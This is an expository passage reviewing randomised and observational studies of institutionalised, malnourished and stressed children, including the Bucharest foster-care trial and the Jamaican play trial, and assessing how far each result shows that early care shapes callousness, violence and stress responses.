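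That left 136 children with an average age of about 22 months. They had spent an average of 89 per cent of their lives in institutions, and 70 had never lived anywhere else. After testing them all, the researchers drew numbered slips of paper, one for each child, from a hat and assigned the children alternately to usual care and to foster care, keeping siblings in the same group. Each group had 68 children.

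Foster care hardly existed in Bucharest, so the researchers had to create it. They recruited 56 foster families and paid the foster parents a salary. Social workers visited every week for the first few months and encouraged the parents to commit to the child as they would to their own. American clinicians advised the social workers by phone and webcam.

Drawing lots matters because the screening could miss harm done before birth. Records of pregnancy were poor. The researchers had a gestational age for only 112 children, and many of those figures were unreliable. They could not have adjusted for drinking, infections or bad diet in pregnancy, because they did not know who had been exposed. Random assignment tends to balance the groups even for exposures nobody recorded. Suppose that 23 of the 136 children had some undetected alcohol damage, which would match the 17 per cent in the review.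 A fair draw would put 11 or 12 of them in each group on average, and would nearly always put between seven and 16 in each. The groups can still differ by chance, but an ordinary significance test allows for that. Where the researchers could check, the two groups were similar in age, sex, birth weight, share of life spent in institutions, developmental test scores, height, weight and head size.

The project also recruited 72 children of similar age and sex who were born in the same maternity hospitals and lived with their own families. These children were not randomly assigned, and they differed from the institution children before any institution could have affected them. Their average birth weight was 3.34 kilograms, compared with 2.77 for the institution children, and about 6 per cent were Roma, compared with 26 per cent of the institution children. The family-reared children are a useful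 guide to what is normal in Bucharest, but comparing them with the institution children raises the same doubts about selection that the trial was meant to remove.

Leaving half the children in institutions was uncomfortable, especially for researchers who expected foster care to be better. Zeanah and colleagues said that all 136 would have stayed there without the project, which could not afford homes for everyone, and that they would never have used this design if families had been available. They promised not to interfere if the authorities found a family for any child in either group. Psychiatric News' *Quality Family Placement Has Dramatic Impact on Child Development, AJP Study Finds* reports that after the preliminary results came out, Romania banned institutional care for children under two, and later for those under seven. The first ban exempted severely disabled children, so selection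 would be a much worse problem in a study of Romanian institutions today.

### Why the researchers ignored where the children ended up

Because of the promise not to interfere, many children did not stay in their original placements. By the age of four and a half, only 20 of the 68 children in usual care were still in an institution. Others had gone back to their parents or into new government foster homes, and by age 18 all but 13 were in some kind of family care. In the foster group, 37 of the 65 children whom the researchers had followed up no longer lived with their original foster family by the last teenage assessment.

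The researchers analyzed every child in the group that the draw had assigned, regardless of where the child actually grew up, an approach known as intention-to-treat analysis. Romanian officials decided who moved, and they may have found it easier to place children who were healthy and likeable. Comparing the children by where they ended up would therefore have reintroduced selection bias.

The measured effect of foster care shrinks when children in the usual-care group also move to families. Suppose foster care lowers a problem score by ten points, and half of the usual-care children soon move to families and benefit just as much. The measured difference between the groups will be only five points. A difference that still appears is impressive, but the lack of one may mean only that the two groups had fairly similar childhoods after the first few years.

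### Callousness at age 12

*High-Quality Foster Care Mitigates Callous-Unemotional Traits following Early Deprivation in Boys* (Humphreys, McGoron and colleagues, 2015) reports the trial result most closely related to values. When the children were about twelve and three-quarters, caregivers filled in the Inventory of Callous-Unemotional Traits, which Kumsta and colleagues had used with the ERA adoptees. Scores were available for 95 of the 136 children in the trial and for 50 family-reared children.

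The children who had lived in institutions scored higher on average than those who never had. The groups also differed in birth weight and background, so this could reflect selection as well as deprivation. In the randomised comparison, Pasalich and colleagues found no significant difference between the average scores of the foster and usual-care groups, but the usual-care children were 7.2 times as likely to score above a high cut-off. The benefit of foster care was greater in boys, and the significantly lower scores that Humphreys and colleagues found were also in boys.

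Random assignment rules out the explanation that the usual-care children scored higher because they were born with more disabilities, so this is better evidence about callousness than anything from the adoption studies. Whether the effect was real, and how big it was, are harder to judge.

The cut-off was two standard deviations above the sample average, which is a different kind of standard from the fixed scores other researchers have proposed for the inventory, and a stricter one. If scores followed a bell curve, only about two children in a hundred would reach it. Questionnaire scores often have a long upper tail, so more children may have reached it here, but the number was probably small. A ratio of about seven could mean, for example, that seven usual-care children and one fostered child were above the cut-off. One more fostered child above it would halve the ratio. A cut-off also treats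 a child just below it the same as one who scored zero.

A history of institutional care did not predict which children scored above this cut-off, even though it predicted a higher average score. One possible explanation is that foster care prevents the most extreme callousness but does little for the average child. If fostered children were as unlikely as family-reared children to score above the cut-off, grouping them with the usual-care children would shrink the gap between the institutional group and the family-reared group. But so few children had extreme scores that the pattern could easily be due to chance.

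The result for boys also calls for caution. About half of the 95 children must have been boys, which leaves roughly two dozen in each group. A significant effect in boys and no significant one in girls does not establish that foster care works better for boys, because the estimate for girls may have been less certain. Running several tests also raises the chance of a false positive. Callousness was scored in two ways, and testing each score in all the children, in boys and in girls gives six tests. If the tests were independent and foster care had no effect, the chance of at least one being significant at the 5 per cent level would be 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26 per cent. The tests overlap, so the true figure is lower, but still well above 5 per cent.

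The ratings may also depend on who filled in the questionnaire. A foster mother who has raised a boy since he was two may describe him more kindly than a staff member would, even if his behavior is the same. Random assignment does not remove this bias, because it also affected who later did the rating. The bias probably matters less at age 12 than it did earlier, since many of the usual-care children were also living in families by then.

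The trial supports the modest claim that early foster care made high callousness scores less common, probably in boys and less clearly in girls. Humphreys and colleagues called their findings the first evidence that a psychosocial intervention can prevent callous-unemotional traits. Tulane University's press release, *Don't want to raise a psychopath?*, went further and presented the study as an answer to how to stop a child becoming a psychopath. That is much too strong because, as Pasalich and colleagues point out, callous traits in childhood can change and do not necessarily lead to psychopathy.

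### Response to distress

Humphreys and colleagues also tried to find out why foster care helped. According to NEJM Journal Watch, the researchers had filmed the children with their caregivers at 30 and 42 months and rated how warm the caregivers were and how they responded when the child was upset. In boys, the caregiver's response to distress at 42 months statistically mediated the effect of foster care on callousness at age 12, but warmth did not.

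If comfort when distressed matters and warmth does not, that would support the argument about values, because comfort is a particular social input and general damage would not obviously predict the difference. Wright, Hill and colleagues (2018), in *Maternal sensitivity to distress, attachment and the development of callous‐unemotional traits*, explain that comfort might matter because a child whose own distress gets a sensitive response may learn to respond to the distress of others.

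But the mediation result is much weaker evidence than the comparison between the groups. It combines two links, one from foster care to responsive caregivers and the other from responsive caregivers to less callous boys. Random assignment covers only the first. The study did not randomly assign boys to more or less responsive caregivers, so the second link is a correlation with the same problems as in any other study of parents and children.

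For example, some boys may be easier to comfort than others from birth. A boy who cries openly and settles when picked up makes it easy for a caregiver to respond well. A boy who shows little emotion gives her less to respond to, and may score as unemotional ten years later for the same reason. Responsive care on film would then be followed by low callousness even if the care had made no difference. Random assignment does not rule this out, because both groups included boys of both kinds.

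Caregivers who respond to distress may also talk to children more, be more patient, or keep the same child for longer, and any of these could be the cause. The finding also doesn't show that warmth is unimportant. It may have been harder to rate from a short film, or differed less between foster mothers and institution staff. To show that response to distress matters more than warmth, the researchers would have to compare the two effects directly, and with so few boys the comparison would be very uncertain.

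Even if comfort did make the boys less callous, it may have done so by sparing them months of fear that would have harmed their brain development, rather than by teaching them to care.

### Later results from the trial

In 2023 Humphreys and others on the team published a synthesis of nearly twenty years of results. They combined 7,088 observations of 130 children, followed from 30 months to 16–18 years of age, and again compared the children by their original assignment. Foster care had improved IQ and physical growth, and had reduced anxiety, depression and the symptoms of both attachment disorders (reactive attachment disorder and disinhibited social engagement). The largest effects, about a third to three-fifths of a standard deviation, were on IQ and the attachment disorders. Aggression and other conduct problems improved only in adolescence, and ADHD did not improve.

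The researchers used many measurements, which kept them from picking whichever age or test gave the best result. But they had only 130 children, and they did not include callousness, guilt or generosity among the outcomes. The synthesis is very strong evidence that early family care helps children in general, though it adds little about whether family care changes what they value.

Children whom the project had placed with foster families earlier did better when they were young, but this advantage had faded by adolescence. By then, whether they had stayed with the same foster family mattered more. The project did not assign stability at random, and a child's difficult behavior may lead a foster family to end the placement. However, the children whose placements later broke down had looked much like the others at the start.

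Niu and colleagues studied irritability at 16 in 52 teenagers from the foster group and 55 from usual care. On a scale from 0 to 12, the fostered teenagers averaged 2.59 and those in usual care 3.82, compared with 1.29 for family-reared teenagers. The difference between the randomised groups was 0.40 of a standard deviation, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.02 to 0.78, so it could be anything from trivial to large. The two groups had similar ratings in infancy for how easily they became upset, and adjusting for those ratings did not remove the later difference.

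Irritability correlated with aggression and other conduct problems in these teenagers (r = 0.54), which suggests that foster care might make children less irritable and so reduce the harm they do to others, without changing how much they care about them.

The most recent follow-up, *Long-term cardiometabolic effects of early institutionalization and foster care* (2026), examined the participants at an average age of 22.6. Those randomly assigned to foster care now had a higher body mass index and larger waists than those in the usual-care group. Many of them had gained weight rapidly since infancy, and people with this pattern were the most likely to have metabolic syndrome, a combination of risk factors for heart disease and diabetes. Because body size was measured directly, a caregiver's favourable opinion of the child cannot explain the difference between the groups, and foster care evidently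 changed the children's bodies as well as their relationships.

### A whole family against a whole institution

Random assignment deals with differences the children already had, but it does not separate the effects of their later experiences, because the same draw determined all of those experiences together.

Zeanah and colleagues describe a normal day at St. Catherine's, the largest of the Bucharest institutions. A unit held 12 infants and 24 older children, who woke at 6.30 and were in bed by eight. At meals a caregiver fed several children in turn, a bite at a time, and rarely spoke. Staff worked in three shifts, and a child might meet 17 staff members in a week. Foreign donors had supplied toys and playgrounds, but the staff mostly watched the children play without joining in. Sick children had to stay in bed, and quarantines and staff shortages could keep everyone indoors.

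A child who moved to a foster home gained one or two lasting caregivers who talked to him and came when he cried. He also got different meals, fewer infections, more freedom to move about and more to look at. When the researchers tested the hearing of the 187 children, only 48 per cent passed in both ears, apparently mostly because middle-ear disease was so common. A child who cannot hear well misses much of what people say to him. If foster children had fewer ear infections, better hearing may account for some of the apparent effect of better social contact.

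In the trial, foster care improved growth and IQ as well as social behaviour. We would expect this if foster care prevented general developmental damage, but also if devoted caregivers coaxed children to eat and taught them to talk. Because all these changes followed from the same random assignment, we cannot tell which caused which by comparing the groups.

*Research, Practice, and Policy Perspectives on Issues of Children* criticizes most studies of institutions for recording institutional care only as present or absent. It proposes sorting institutions by what they fail to provide, starting with those that were severely deficient in every respect, like Romania's in the 1990s.

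A trial could isolate one input by varying only that input. Researchers might place every child in a foster home and then train half of the foster parents, chosen at random, to respond to distress. The children in both groups would have similar food, doctors and company, so a later difference in callousness would be much easier to interpret. BEIP gave all its foster parents the same support, so it could not make this comparison.

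## Could malnutrition explain the effects?

The Bucharest trial could not separate the effects of food from those of care, and the ERA researchers had the same problem with most of the children they studied. But some children were a normal weight when they arrived, despite a long time in the institutions, and others were underweight after a short stay. Comparing these children gives some idea of how much of the harm came from hunger.

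### Low weight and long stays

In the ERA study, subnutrition means a body weight at arrival more than 1.5 standard deviations below the UK norm for the child's age and sex. If weights follow a bell curve, about 7% of British children are that light. Mackes, Golm and colleagues (2020) report in *Early childhood deprivation is associated with alterations in adult brain structure* that about 69% of the Romanian adoptees were.

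The ERA researchers grouped the children by weight at arrival and by whether they had spent more than six months in deprivation. If either low weight or long deprivation had done all the lasting harm, we would expect this pattern:

| Weight at arrival | Under six months of deprivation | Over six months of deprivation |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Little harm on either explanation | Harm only if long deprivation is to blame |
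| Low | Harm only if low weight is to blame | Harm on either explanation |

The results mostly point to long deprivation rather than malnutrition. Up to age 11, subnutrition had a substantial effect only on IQ, while more than six months of deprivation affected every outcome, including the social ones. Children deprived for more than six months also had smaller heads, even when their weight was normal. So children could end up socially unusual without being underweight, and those who were underweight after a short period of deprivation usually did not.

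The comparison is less clear than the table suggests, because underweight children who stayed longer had probably also gone hungry for longer. The most informative children are therefore those who stayed a long time but were a normal weight on arrival, though how much they can tell us about the role of malnutrition depends heavily on how well fed they really were.

### What a normal weight can hide

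A child's weight shows roughly whether the child has had enough calories, but not whether they have had enough iron, iodine or zinc, which a growing brain also needs. A toddler who lives mainly on thin porridge and sugar could be a normal weight and still be seriously short of iron. Mackes and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure what the individual adoptees had eaten, so they could not test this possibility.

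The researchers also relied on a single weighing, at arrival. A boy who nearly starved in his first six months and then got more food might have caught up in weight by the time he reached England, though perhaps not in brain growth. The "normal" range was wide enough to include a girl 1.4 standard deviations below the norm, who would be lighter than about 92 per cent of British girls her age. If the long-stay children in the normal group tended to be nearer the cut-off than the short-stay children, hunger could still explain part of the difference between them.

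For these reasons, the comparison might underestimate the effect of bad food. But poor care can also cause low weight, as Bakwin's wasting infants at Bellevue suggested, and in that case the comparison would overestimate the effect of food.

*Emotional Deprivation in Children* (Rogol, 2020) reviews the research on care and growth, and the answer seems to depend on age. In one study, 16 infants who had been failing to grow gained weight in hospital once they had enough calories, whether they got "minimal" or "high intensity" mothering. They kept gaining at home while a member of the research team made sure they ate enough. Some mothers admitted withholding food. A baby's weight therefore seems to depend mostly on food, which someone has to provide.

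Emotional deprivation seems able to slow growth in children over two or three, even when they have enough to eat. The pituitary gland releases too little growth hormone, and its output recovers when the child moves to a better environment. According to Rogol, this recovery is much too quick for extra calories alone to explain.

The British nutritionist Elsie Widdowson found an example by accident. In a 1951 *Lancet* article, she described two orphanages in Germany, each with about 50 children between four and 14, all living on the same official rations. She followed the children's weight and height for a year. After six months she gave one orphanage extra bread, jam and orange juice, expecting its children to grow faster than the others. Those children had been gaining more weight than the others until then, but they gained less once they had the extra food.

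The matrons had changed at the same time as the food. The orphanage that got the extra food had lost a cheerful matron who was fond of the children. Her replacement was a stern woman who had previously run the other orphanage, where she often chose mealtimes to scold children in front of everyone. The eight favourites she brought with her gained more weight than the rest.

The study covered only two orphanages and one change of matron, so something else could have caused the reversal, such as an illness in one of the homes. But differences in rations can't easily explain it, because the children who were offered more food grew less. The matron may still have affected growth partly through eating, since a child who is crying at the table may well not finish his dinner. If so, a researcher who knew only the children's weights might have blamed the rations for harm the matron had caused.

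The same thing could have happened in Romania. A nurse who was fond of a particular baby may have spent longer feeding him, so he had more company than the others and arrived in England heavier. Part of the apparent effect of low weight on IQ could then be an effect of receiving less care. The long-stay children of normal weight would also probably have received better care than most. If they still had social difficulties, the full effect of missing care may have been worse than the comparison suggests.

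### Brain size in adulthood

Mackes and colleagues analysed brain scans of 67 ERA participants who had lived in Romanian institutions and 21 of the UK adoptees, about 40 per cent of each original group. The participants were between 23 and 28, so the Romanian adoptees had lived outside the institutions for more than twenty years.

The Romanian adoptees' brains were on average 8.57 per cent smaller than those of the UK adoptees, a difference of 1.13 standard deviations. The Romanian adoptees had been deprived for between three and 41 months, and each extra month was associated with a brain about 3 cubic centimetres smaller. At that rate, the person deprived longest would be expected to have a brain about 114 cubic centimetres (38 × 3) smaller than the person deprived for the shortest time, a difference of roughly a tenth of total brain volume.

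Many of the other ERA outcomes got worse in a step at about six months of deprivation, whereas brain volume fell steadily with longer deprivation. If smaller brains caused the adoptees' problems, we might expect the problems to increase steadily too. Perhaps the problems appear only below a certain brain size, or perhaps brain size has little to do with some of them.

The researchers then tested several other explanations for the link with length of deprivation:

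- **Small bodies.** Deprived children often grow up short, and short people tend to have slightly smaller brains. Before the researchers allowed for height, an extra standard deviation of deprivation went with a brain 0.31 of a standard deviation smaller. Afterwards the figure was 0.20, which was still significant (P = 0.03).
- **Harm before birth.** Adoptees with longer stays had not been lighter at birth (P = 0.37).
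- **Genes.** Adoptees with longer stays did not have more of the gene variants associated with a small skull (P = 0.56).
- **Hunger.** Adoptees who had been heavier at arrival tended to have larger brains, but the association just missed statistical significance (P = 0.06). Allowing for arrival weight did not change the result for length of deprivation.

The first three checks are useful but limited. Height depends on food and perhaps on care, so adjusting for it may remove some of the effects the researchers were looking for. Birth weight doesn't reflect some kinds of harm, including much of the damage alcohol can do. The genetic scores available at the time predicted little of the variation in brain size, so a real genetic difference between early and late adoptees could easily have gone unnoticed.

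The check for malnutrition is the important one here, and the researchers dismissed malnutrition too quickly. Each extra standard deviation of weight on arrival went with a brain 0.19 of a standard deviation larger (P = 0.06), with a rough 95 per cent interval from just below zero to 0.39. This result does not rule out an effect. It is compatible with arrival weight making no difference, but also with it mattering as much as length of deprivation did. Length of deprivation still predicted brain volume after the researchers allowed for weight, which is more reassuring, but weight is a poor guide to what a child has eaten.

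Mackes and colleagues concluded that the causes of the smaller brains were largely psychosocial, but a safer conclusion is that low weight does not explain most of the difference. Missing nutrients might explain some of it, and the researchers say that chronic stress could also have altered the brain. Psychosocial causes could include more than the absence of a caregiver, because the children also had no toys and spent their days in cots.

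The Romanian adoptees who were scanned also scored 11.4 IQ points lower than the UK adoptees, and the mediation analysis attributed about half of the gap (5.5 points) to smaller brains. In earlier ERA analyses, head size had not mediated the effect on IQ. One likely reason for the difference is that head circumference is only a crude measure of brain size. The age at testing may also matter, since most adoptees had caught up to the normal range of IQ by adulthood. The new result comes from 88 people, and because the researchers measured their brains and IQs in the same period, it cannot establish that the smaller brains came first and lowered IQ.

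Brain volume also accounted for about a third of the difference in ADHD symptoms. It accounted for no detectable part of the difference in autistic symptoms, but that difference was small in this sample. The researchers did not look at callousness, guilt or generosity. They measured the amygdala, which is closely involved in emotion, and found no difference after adjusting for whole-brain size. A few areas of the cortex differed in relative size, and some of them were larger in the deprived group. The clearest finding is that the whole brain was smaller, which is what we would expect from general developmental damage, but a person with a brain 8 per cent smaller than average can still be very kind.

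### A trial of food and play in Jamaica

A better way to separate the effects of food and social input is to give some children one, some the other, some both and some neither. Researchers in Kingston, Jamaica, did this in 1987. They went house to house in poor neighbourhoods and recruited 129 stunted children aged 9 to 24 months. Stunted means more than two standard deviations below the reference height for their age.

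Walker, Chang and colleagues describe the design in *Cognitive, psychosocial, and behaviour gains at age 31 years*. The researchers randomly assigned each child to receive a food supplement, play sessions, both or neither for two years, with about 32 children in each group. The supplement was a kilogram of milk-based formula a week. For the play sessions, a health worker visited the home, showed the mother how to play with her child, and encouraged her to respond to the child, talk more and give more praise. The worker also left homemade toys and picture books and exchanged them the following week.

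Half of the children in the play groups and half of those in the other groups got the supplement, so the researchers could estimate the effect of play separately from the effect of food. Every family, including those in the group with neither, had a weekly visit from a health worker and free medical care, so neither regular visits nor better medical care can explain the difference between the groups.

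*Early childhood stimulation benefits adult competence and reduces violent behavior* (2011) reports on 105 of the participants at age 22. Those who had had play sessions were less likely to report serious violence (odds ratio 0.33, 95 per cent interval 0.11 to 0.93). If 30 in every 100 people without play sessions had been seriously violent, an odds ratio of 0.33 would mean about 12 in 100 among those with them, though the interval allows for anything from about five to 28. Participants who had had play sessions also reported fewer fights, but that difference was not quite significant. The supplement had no significant benefit on any adult outcome.

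This is some of the best evidence that social experience matters in its own right, and that violence depends on more than food. But it does not show that early hunger is harmless. The children were already stunted when the trial began, and some of the damage may have been irreversible. A kilogram of formula may not have been enough, especially if a hungry family shared it. Only about half of the participants at 22 had received the supplement, so the researchers could have missed a moderate benefit.

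The Jamaican children in the trial also experienced a different kind of deprivation from the children in Romania, since they lived at home with their mothers throughout. The play sessions improved the care they already had. Because the sessions combined conversation, praise, toys and books, we cannot tell from the trial which of these helped.

The effects of food and teaching are harder to separate when a programme improves both, as a trial in Mauritius did. *Nutrition, Sleep, and Exercise as Healthy Behaviors in Schizotypy* (Wong and Raine, 2022) describes a preschool programme that gave 100 children better meals, more exercise and far more attention from teachers between the ages of three and five. It had one teacher for every five or six children, while ordinary schools had one for every 30. At 17, the children had fewer schizotypal traits, such as suspiciousness, odd beliefs and a lack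 of close friends, and the benefit was greatest in those who had been malnourished at three. Adrian Raine later found that the children had also eaten two and a half more portions of fish a week and suggested that the fish might have helped, but the extra attention from teachers might have helped too.

### Why violence fell, and whether it stayed down

Violence is relevant to values, but people can become less violent without coming to care more about others. At 22, the participants who had received play sessions also had IQs 6.3 points higher, more education and fewer symptoms of depression. A young man who does better at school may find a job and spend less time on the street with people who carry knives. He may also be better at talking his way out of a quarrel. Or he may care more about not hurting anyone, perhaps because his mother was more responsive to him. The violence results alone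 are consistent with all of these explanations.

Walker and colleagues assessed 95 participants at age 31, 48 of whom had had play sessions, and the difference in violence was no longer clear. The play group still did somewhat better on fights and weapons other than guns, but the difference was not significant after correcting for testing more than one kind of violence (P = 0.093). It did slightly worse on guns and gangs. Walker and colleagues suggest that the difference may have been clearer at 22 because that is a more dangerous age.

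By contrast, the IQ advantage of about six points had lasted. If higher IQ had kept the young people out of violence, we might expect their lower rate of violence to have lasted too, unless IQ matters mainly at the age when most of the fighting happens. A lasting change in values should also have produced a lasting difference, with the same exception.

The researchers also compared both groups with neighbours who had not been stunted as toddlers. These neighbours had considerably higher IQs than either group but were also more violent. This contradicts the simple account in which bad food lowers IQ and low IQ makes people violent. But stunting was not randomly assigned, and the neighbours may have differed in other ways. For example, bigger, stronger young men may be more inclined to fight because they are more likely to win.

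The most direct evidence about values at 31 comes from a short personality questionnaire. The two groups scored almost the same on agreeableness, the trait of people who tend to describe themselves as sympathetic and warm (11.8 with play sessions and 11.7 without). The play group was clearly more conscientious, scored higher for grit, and took fewer risks with health and work. So the sessions seem to have made people better at persevering and planning, but there is no sign that they made them kinder. The questionnaire had only ten items for five traits, though, and could easily have missed a modest difference in kindness.

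The fall in violence at 22 more likely came from better thinking, mood and prospects than from a change in what the young people valued. All three improved in the trial, while the one trait close to concern for others did not change. This conclusion is tentative because the researchers did not measure guilt or empathy at 22, when the difference in violence appeared.

### Malnourished infants who had families

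In Barbados, the psychiatrist Janina Galler and her colleagues studied nearly the reverse of a well-fed orphanage: children who had been badly malnourished in their first year but grew up with their families. *Spectral quantitative and semi-quantitative EEG provide complementary information* describes the sample: 129 children born between 1967 and 1972 who had weighed less than three-quarters of the expected weight for their age, and 129 healthy classmates of the same age and sex. The researchers chose only children with a normal birth weight and no complications at birth, which reduces the chance that they were already damaged. After leaving hospital, the malnourished children joined a government programme that provided subsidised food, medical care, home visits and a nursery until they were 12.

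These children also had social problems, so we cannot confidently rule out a year of hunger as a cause of the problems seen in Romanian adoptees. When the children were between five and 11, Galler asked their teachers to describe their behaviour without knowing which of them had been malnourished. The malnourished children paid less attention, were less emotionally stable and had poorer social skills, and differences in IQ did not explain this. *Behavioral Effects of Childhood Malnutrition* reports attention problems in 60 per cent of them, compared with 15 per cent of the others, and more aggression in late childhood and adolescence.

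As teenagers, they also reported more conduct problems than their classmates. Childhood IQ and home conditions partly accounted for the difference, so here too some of the bad behaviour may have come from trouble with thinking.

The differences lasted into middle age. At about 40, 77 of the malnourished group and 57 of their former classmates filled in a detailed personality questionnaire. Science News' *Early malnutrition bodes ill for adult personality* reports that the malnourished group described themselves as more anxious, hostile and mistrustful, and as less warm and cooperative. About a third scored high for emotional distress, compared with 7 per cent of the classmates. They also rated themselves as less altruistic and more self-centred. Nothing else in the research on deprived children comes closer to measuring values. The general pattern held when the researchers left out people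 with low IQs.

At face value, this finding seems to weaken the argument that human values depend on particular social experiences. These people had mothers but still reported caring less about others, apparently because they had too little to eat as babies. Hunger might then also explain why an orphanage child seems callous.

But the Barbados children may have lacked more than food, since a baby hospitalized with severe malnutrition at seven months has often faced other hardships too. According to Science News, many of the mothers reported symptoms of depression, which can make it difficult for a mother to play with her baby or comfort it. The classmates went to the same schools but may not have had the same sort of care at home.

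Maltreatment further complicates the question. In *Childhood malnutrition and maltreatment are linked with personality disorder symptoms in adulthood*, Hock, Bryce and colleagues (2018) note that the malnourished group were more likely to report childhood maltreatment. Wong and Raine recount that, in the same study, early malnutrition was associated with symptoms of schizoid and schizotypal personality disorder, which involve detachment from other people. The association was no longer significant after the researchers allowed for maltreatment.

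This could mean that maltreatment caused the damage and malnutrition happened to occur in the same families. It could also mean that malnutrition came first and made maltreatment more likely by making children more difficult. The malnourished group had also grown up to be more mistrustful, so some of them may have been more likely to remember their parents as cruel. In either of the last two cases, adjusting for maltreatment would hide part of the effect of malnutrition.

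Some evidence suggests that hungry children are harder to look after. Jama, Khan and Collins (2026), in *The putative role of the microbiota in the development of neuropsychiatric disorders*, compare the Barbados and Jamaican studies and note that the stunted Jamaican toddlers were fussier and less happy than other children. A mother may talk and play less with a baby who whimpers all day and does not smile back. So hunger can result from missing social input and also cause it, and even a child with a family may get less social input because he is malnourished.

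Studies of famines help separate the effects of hunger from those of missing care, because famines strike well-off and affectionate families as well as troubled ones. Neugebauer and colleagues report that people whose mothers were pregnant with them during the Dutch famine of the Second World War had a higher risk of antisocial personality disorder, a diagnosis for people who persistently violate the rights of others. Most of these people presumably grew up with their own mothers, so a missing caregiver is unlikely to explain the higher risk. Hunger before birth may therefore be enough to make some people treat others worse, although the mothers were also living through a war, and their fear may have affected their babies too.

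## Could chronic stress explain the social effects?

Stress is much harder to separate from missing care than hunger is. Anyone can feed a baby without becoming its caregiver, so researchers can at least look for children who had enough food but no stable care. But a baby can't warm itself, change its own nappy or get away from a loud noise, so it cries, and normally a caregiver comes to help. Without a caregiver, these ordinary discomforts last far longer, which makes losing one stressful in itself. Nobody can relieve that stress without also providing much of the missing care.

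### How the stress system works

The body responds to fright or pain in two ways. The autonomic nervous system, which controls the heart and other organs without conscious effort, reacts within seconds. Its sympathetic branch speeds up the heart and raises blood pressure, and its parasympathetic branch slows the heart again.

The hormonal response takes minutes. The hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain, releases a hormone that makes the pituitary gland release a second one. The second hormone makes the adrenal glands, above the kidneys, release cortisol. Cortisol raises blood sugar, among other effects, and once enough of it reaches the brain, the hypothalamus and pituitary release less of their hormones. Researchers call this chain the HPA axis, after its three parts. *Consequences of early adverse rearing experience (EARE) on development* describes a normal daily rhythm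 in which cortisol peaks about 20 minutes after waking and declines over the rest of the day.

Caregivers help regulate an infant's stress response. According to *How Early Experience Shapes Human Development*, responsive care seems to dampen the infant's cortisol response and speed up recovery. A baby in one of the Bucharest institutions, where the staff kept changing, would have had much less of this help.

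### Harm from stress or from missing experience

Chronic stress is one of two explanations for how the loss of a caregiver could make a child socially unusual. On this account, long periods of distress alter the developing brain, which leads to the odd behaviour. *Environmental and neurodevelopmental contributors to youth mental illness* describes one version, the stress acceleration hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, children without reliable parents have to calm themselves, so the brain circuits that control emotion mature early. Early maturation may help at the time but leave the children worse at managing their emotions later.

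On the missing-experience account, the social effects arise because the baby never learned that crying brings somebody, never exchanged smiles with a familiar face, and was never comforted. This explanation does not depend on whether the baby was also distressed.

If chronic stress causes the social problems, other severe and lasting stresses, such as violence at home, should produce much the same problems, and a child who missed social experience but somehow stayed calm should do fairly well. The children whose stress systems changed most should also have the worst social difficulties. If missing social experience causes the problems, the calm child should still have them, and a frightened child with an attentive parent should have fewer problems, or different ones.

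Much of the evidence fits both chronic stress and missing social input. One example is the finding that caregivers' response to distress may have made the Bucharest boys less callous, because a caregiver who picks up a crying boy ends his distress and also shows him what comforting is.

### Stress responses in the Bucharest trial

In *Causal effects of the early caregiving environment on development of stress response*, McLaughlin, Sheridan and colleagues (2015) tested 138 children from the Bucharest study at about age 13: 48 from the foster group, 43 from usual care and 47 from ordinary families. The children prepared and gave a speech and did arithmetic while others assessed them. They also received negative feedback in a task about how other children judged them, and played a game designed to frustrate them. The researchers measured the children's heart activity, blood pressure and salivary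 cortisol.

Rats and mice repeatedly separated from their mothers usually grow up to overreact to stress, but the children in usual care underreacted. Their cortisol rose less than the fostered children's (P = 0.016), and their heart rate and diastolic blood pressure rose less during the speech. The fostered children responded more like children from ordinary families, though their cortisol response was still somewhat weak.

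Most of the individual results are not very strong. The researchers compared the two randomised groups on five measures of heart activity and blood pressure in each of five parts of the session, making 25 comparisons. Six had P values of 0.05 or less, most of them close to 0.05, when one or two would be expected by chance. But all six differences were in the same direction, and so was the cortisol result, so foster care probably did affect the stress system.

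Earlier studies of institutional care, which could not assign children at random, had mixed results on whether it raises or blunts cortisol responses to stress. *Early childhood stress responses to psychosocial stressors* reviewed four studies of adoption and institutional rearing, which reported two findings of raised responses, five of blunted responses and six of no difference.

McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the children's stress systems were overactive in infancy and later became less responsive. For example, the pituitary might have lost some of its receptors for a hormone from the hypothalamus. This is plausible, but the researchers first tested the children's stress responses at age 12, so they could not tell whether the early overactivity had occurred.

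Children who moved to foster care before 24 months had stronger cortisol responses than those who moved later (P = 0.002). That suggests a sensitive period, although children were randomly assigned only to whether they went to foster care, not to the age at which they moved.

All this is good evidence that early care affects the stress system, but it does not establish that the stress system affects how children treat other people. Children's attitudes to other people might instead affect their stress responses. A teenager who doesn't much mind what people think of him has less reason to get worked up about giving a speech, so his weak response could be a result of his social indifference. It fits this explanation that foster care made a clear difference to the children's responses when other people were judging them, but no detectable difference in the frustrating game. The game was only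 mildly stressful for everyone, though, so a difference there would have been hard to detect.

### Does early deprivation make later stress worse?

Early stress may also leave children vulnerable, so that later misfortunes trigger the problems. Psychologists call this stress sensitisation. Wade, Zeanah and colleagues (2019), in *Stress sensitization among severely neglected children and protection by social enrichment*, tested it with 134 children from the Bucharest study. At 12, the children reported which of 30 stressful events had happened to them or their families in the past year. When the children were 16, teachers and caregivers rated their externalising problems, which include aggression, defiance, conduct problems and ADHD.

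In the usual-care group, each additional event at age 12 was associated with externalising problems 0.18 standard deviations higher at 16 (95 per cent interval 0.01 to 0.36), compared with 0.02 in the foster group (−0.09 to 0.12). The groups differed more for events outside a child's control, such as a death in the family, with estimates of 0.32 in usual care and 0.05 in foster care. All these estimates are adjusted for how many problems the children already had at 12.

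Wade and colleagues took this as experimental evidence that foster care protects children against later stress. That is a bit too confident, because the difference between the groups is uncertain. A rough calculation from the published intervals gives a difference of 0.16 for all events, which chance could easily produce (P ≈ 0.12), and 0.27 for uncontrollable events, which is borderline (P ≈ 0.05). A separate analysis of the children who had lived in institutions is more convincing. Uncontrollable events predicted more problems in those who had spent a larger share of their lives there (P = 0.01).

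If the effect is real, it gives some support to the stress account of bad behaviour and less to the idea that these children lack values. A boy who becomes aggressive after his grandmother dies may be upset because he cared about her.

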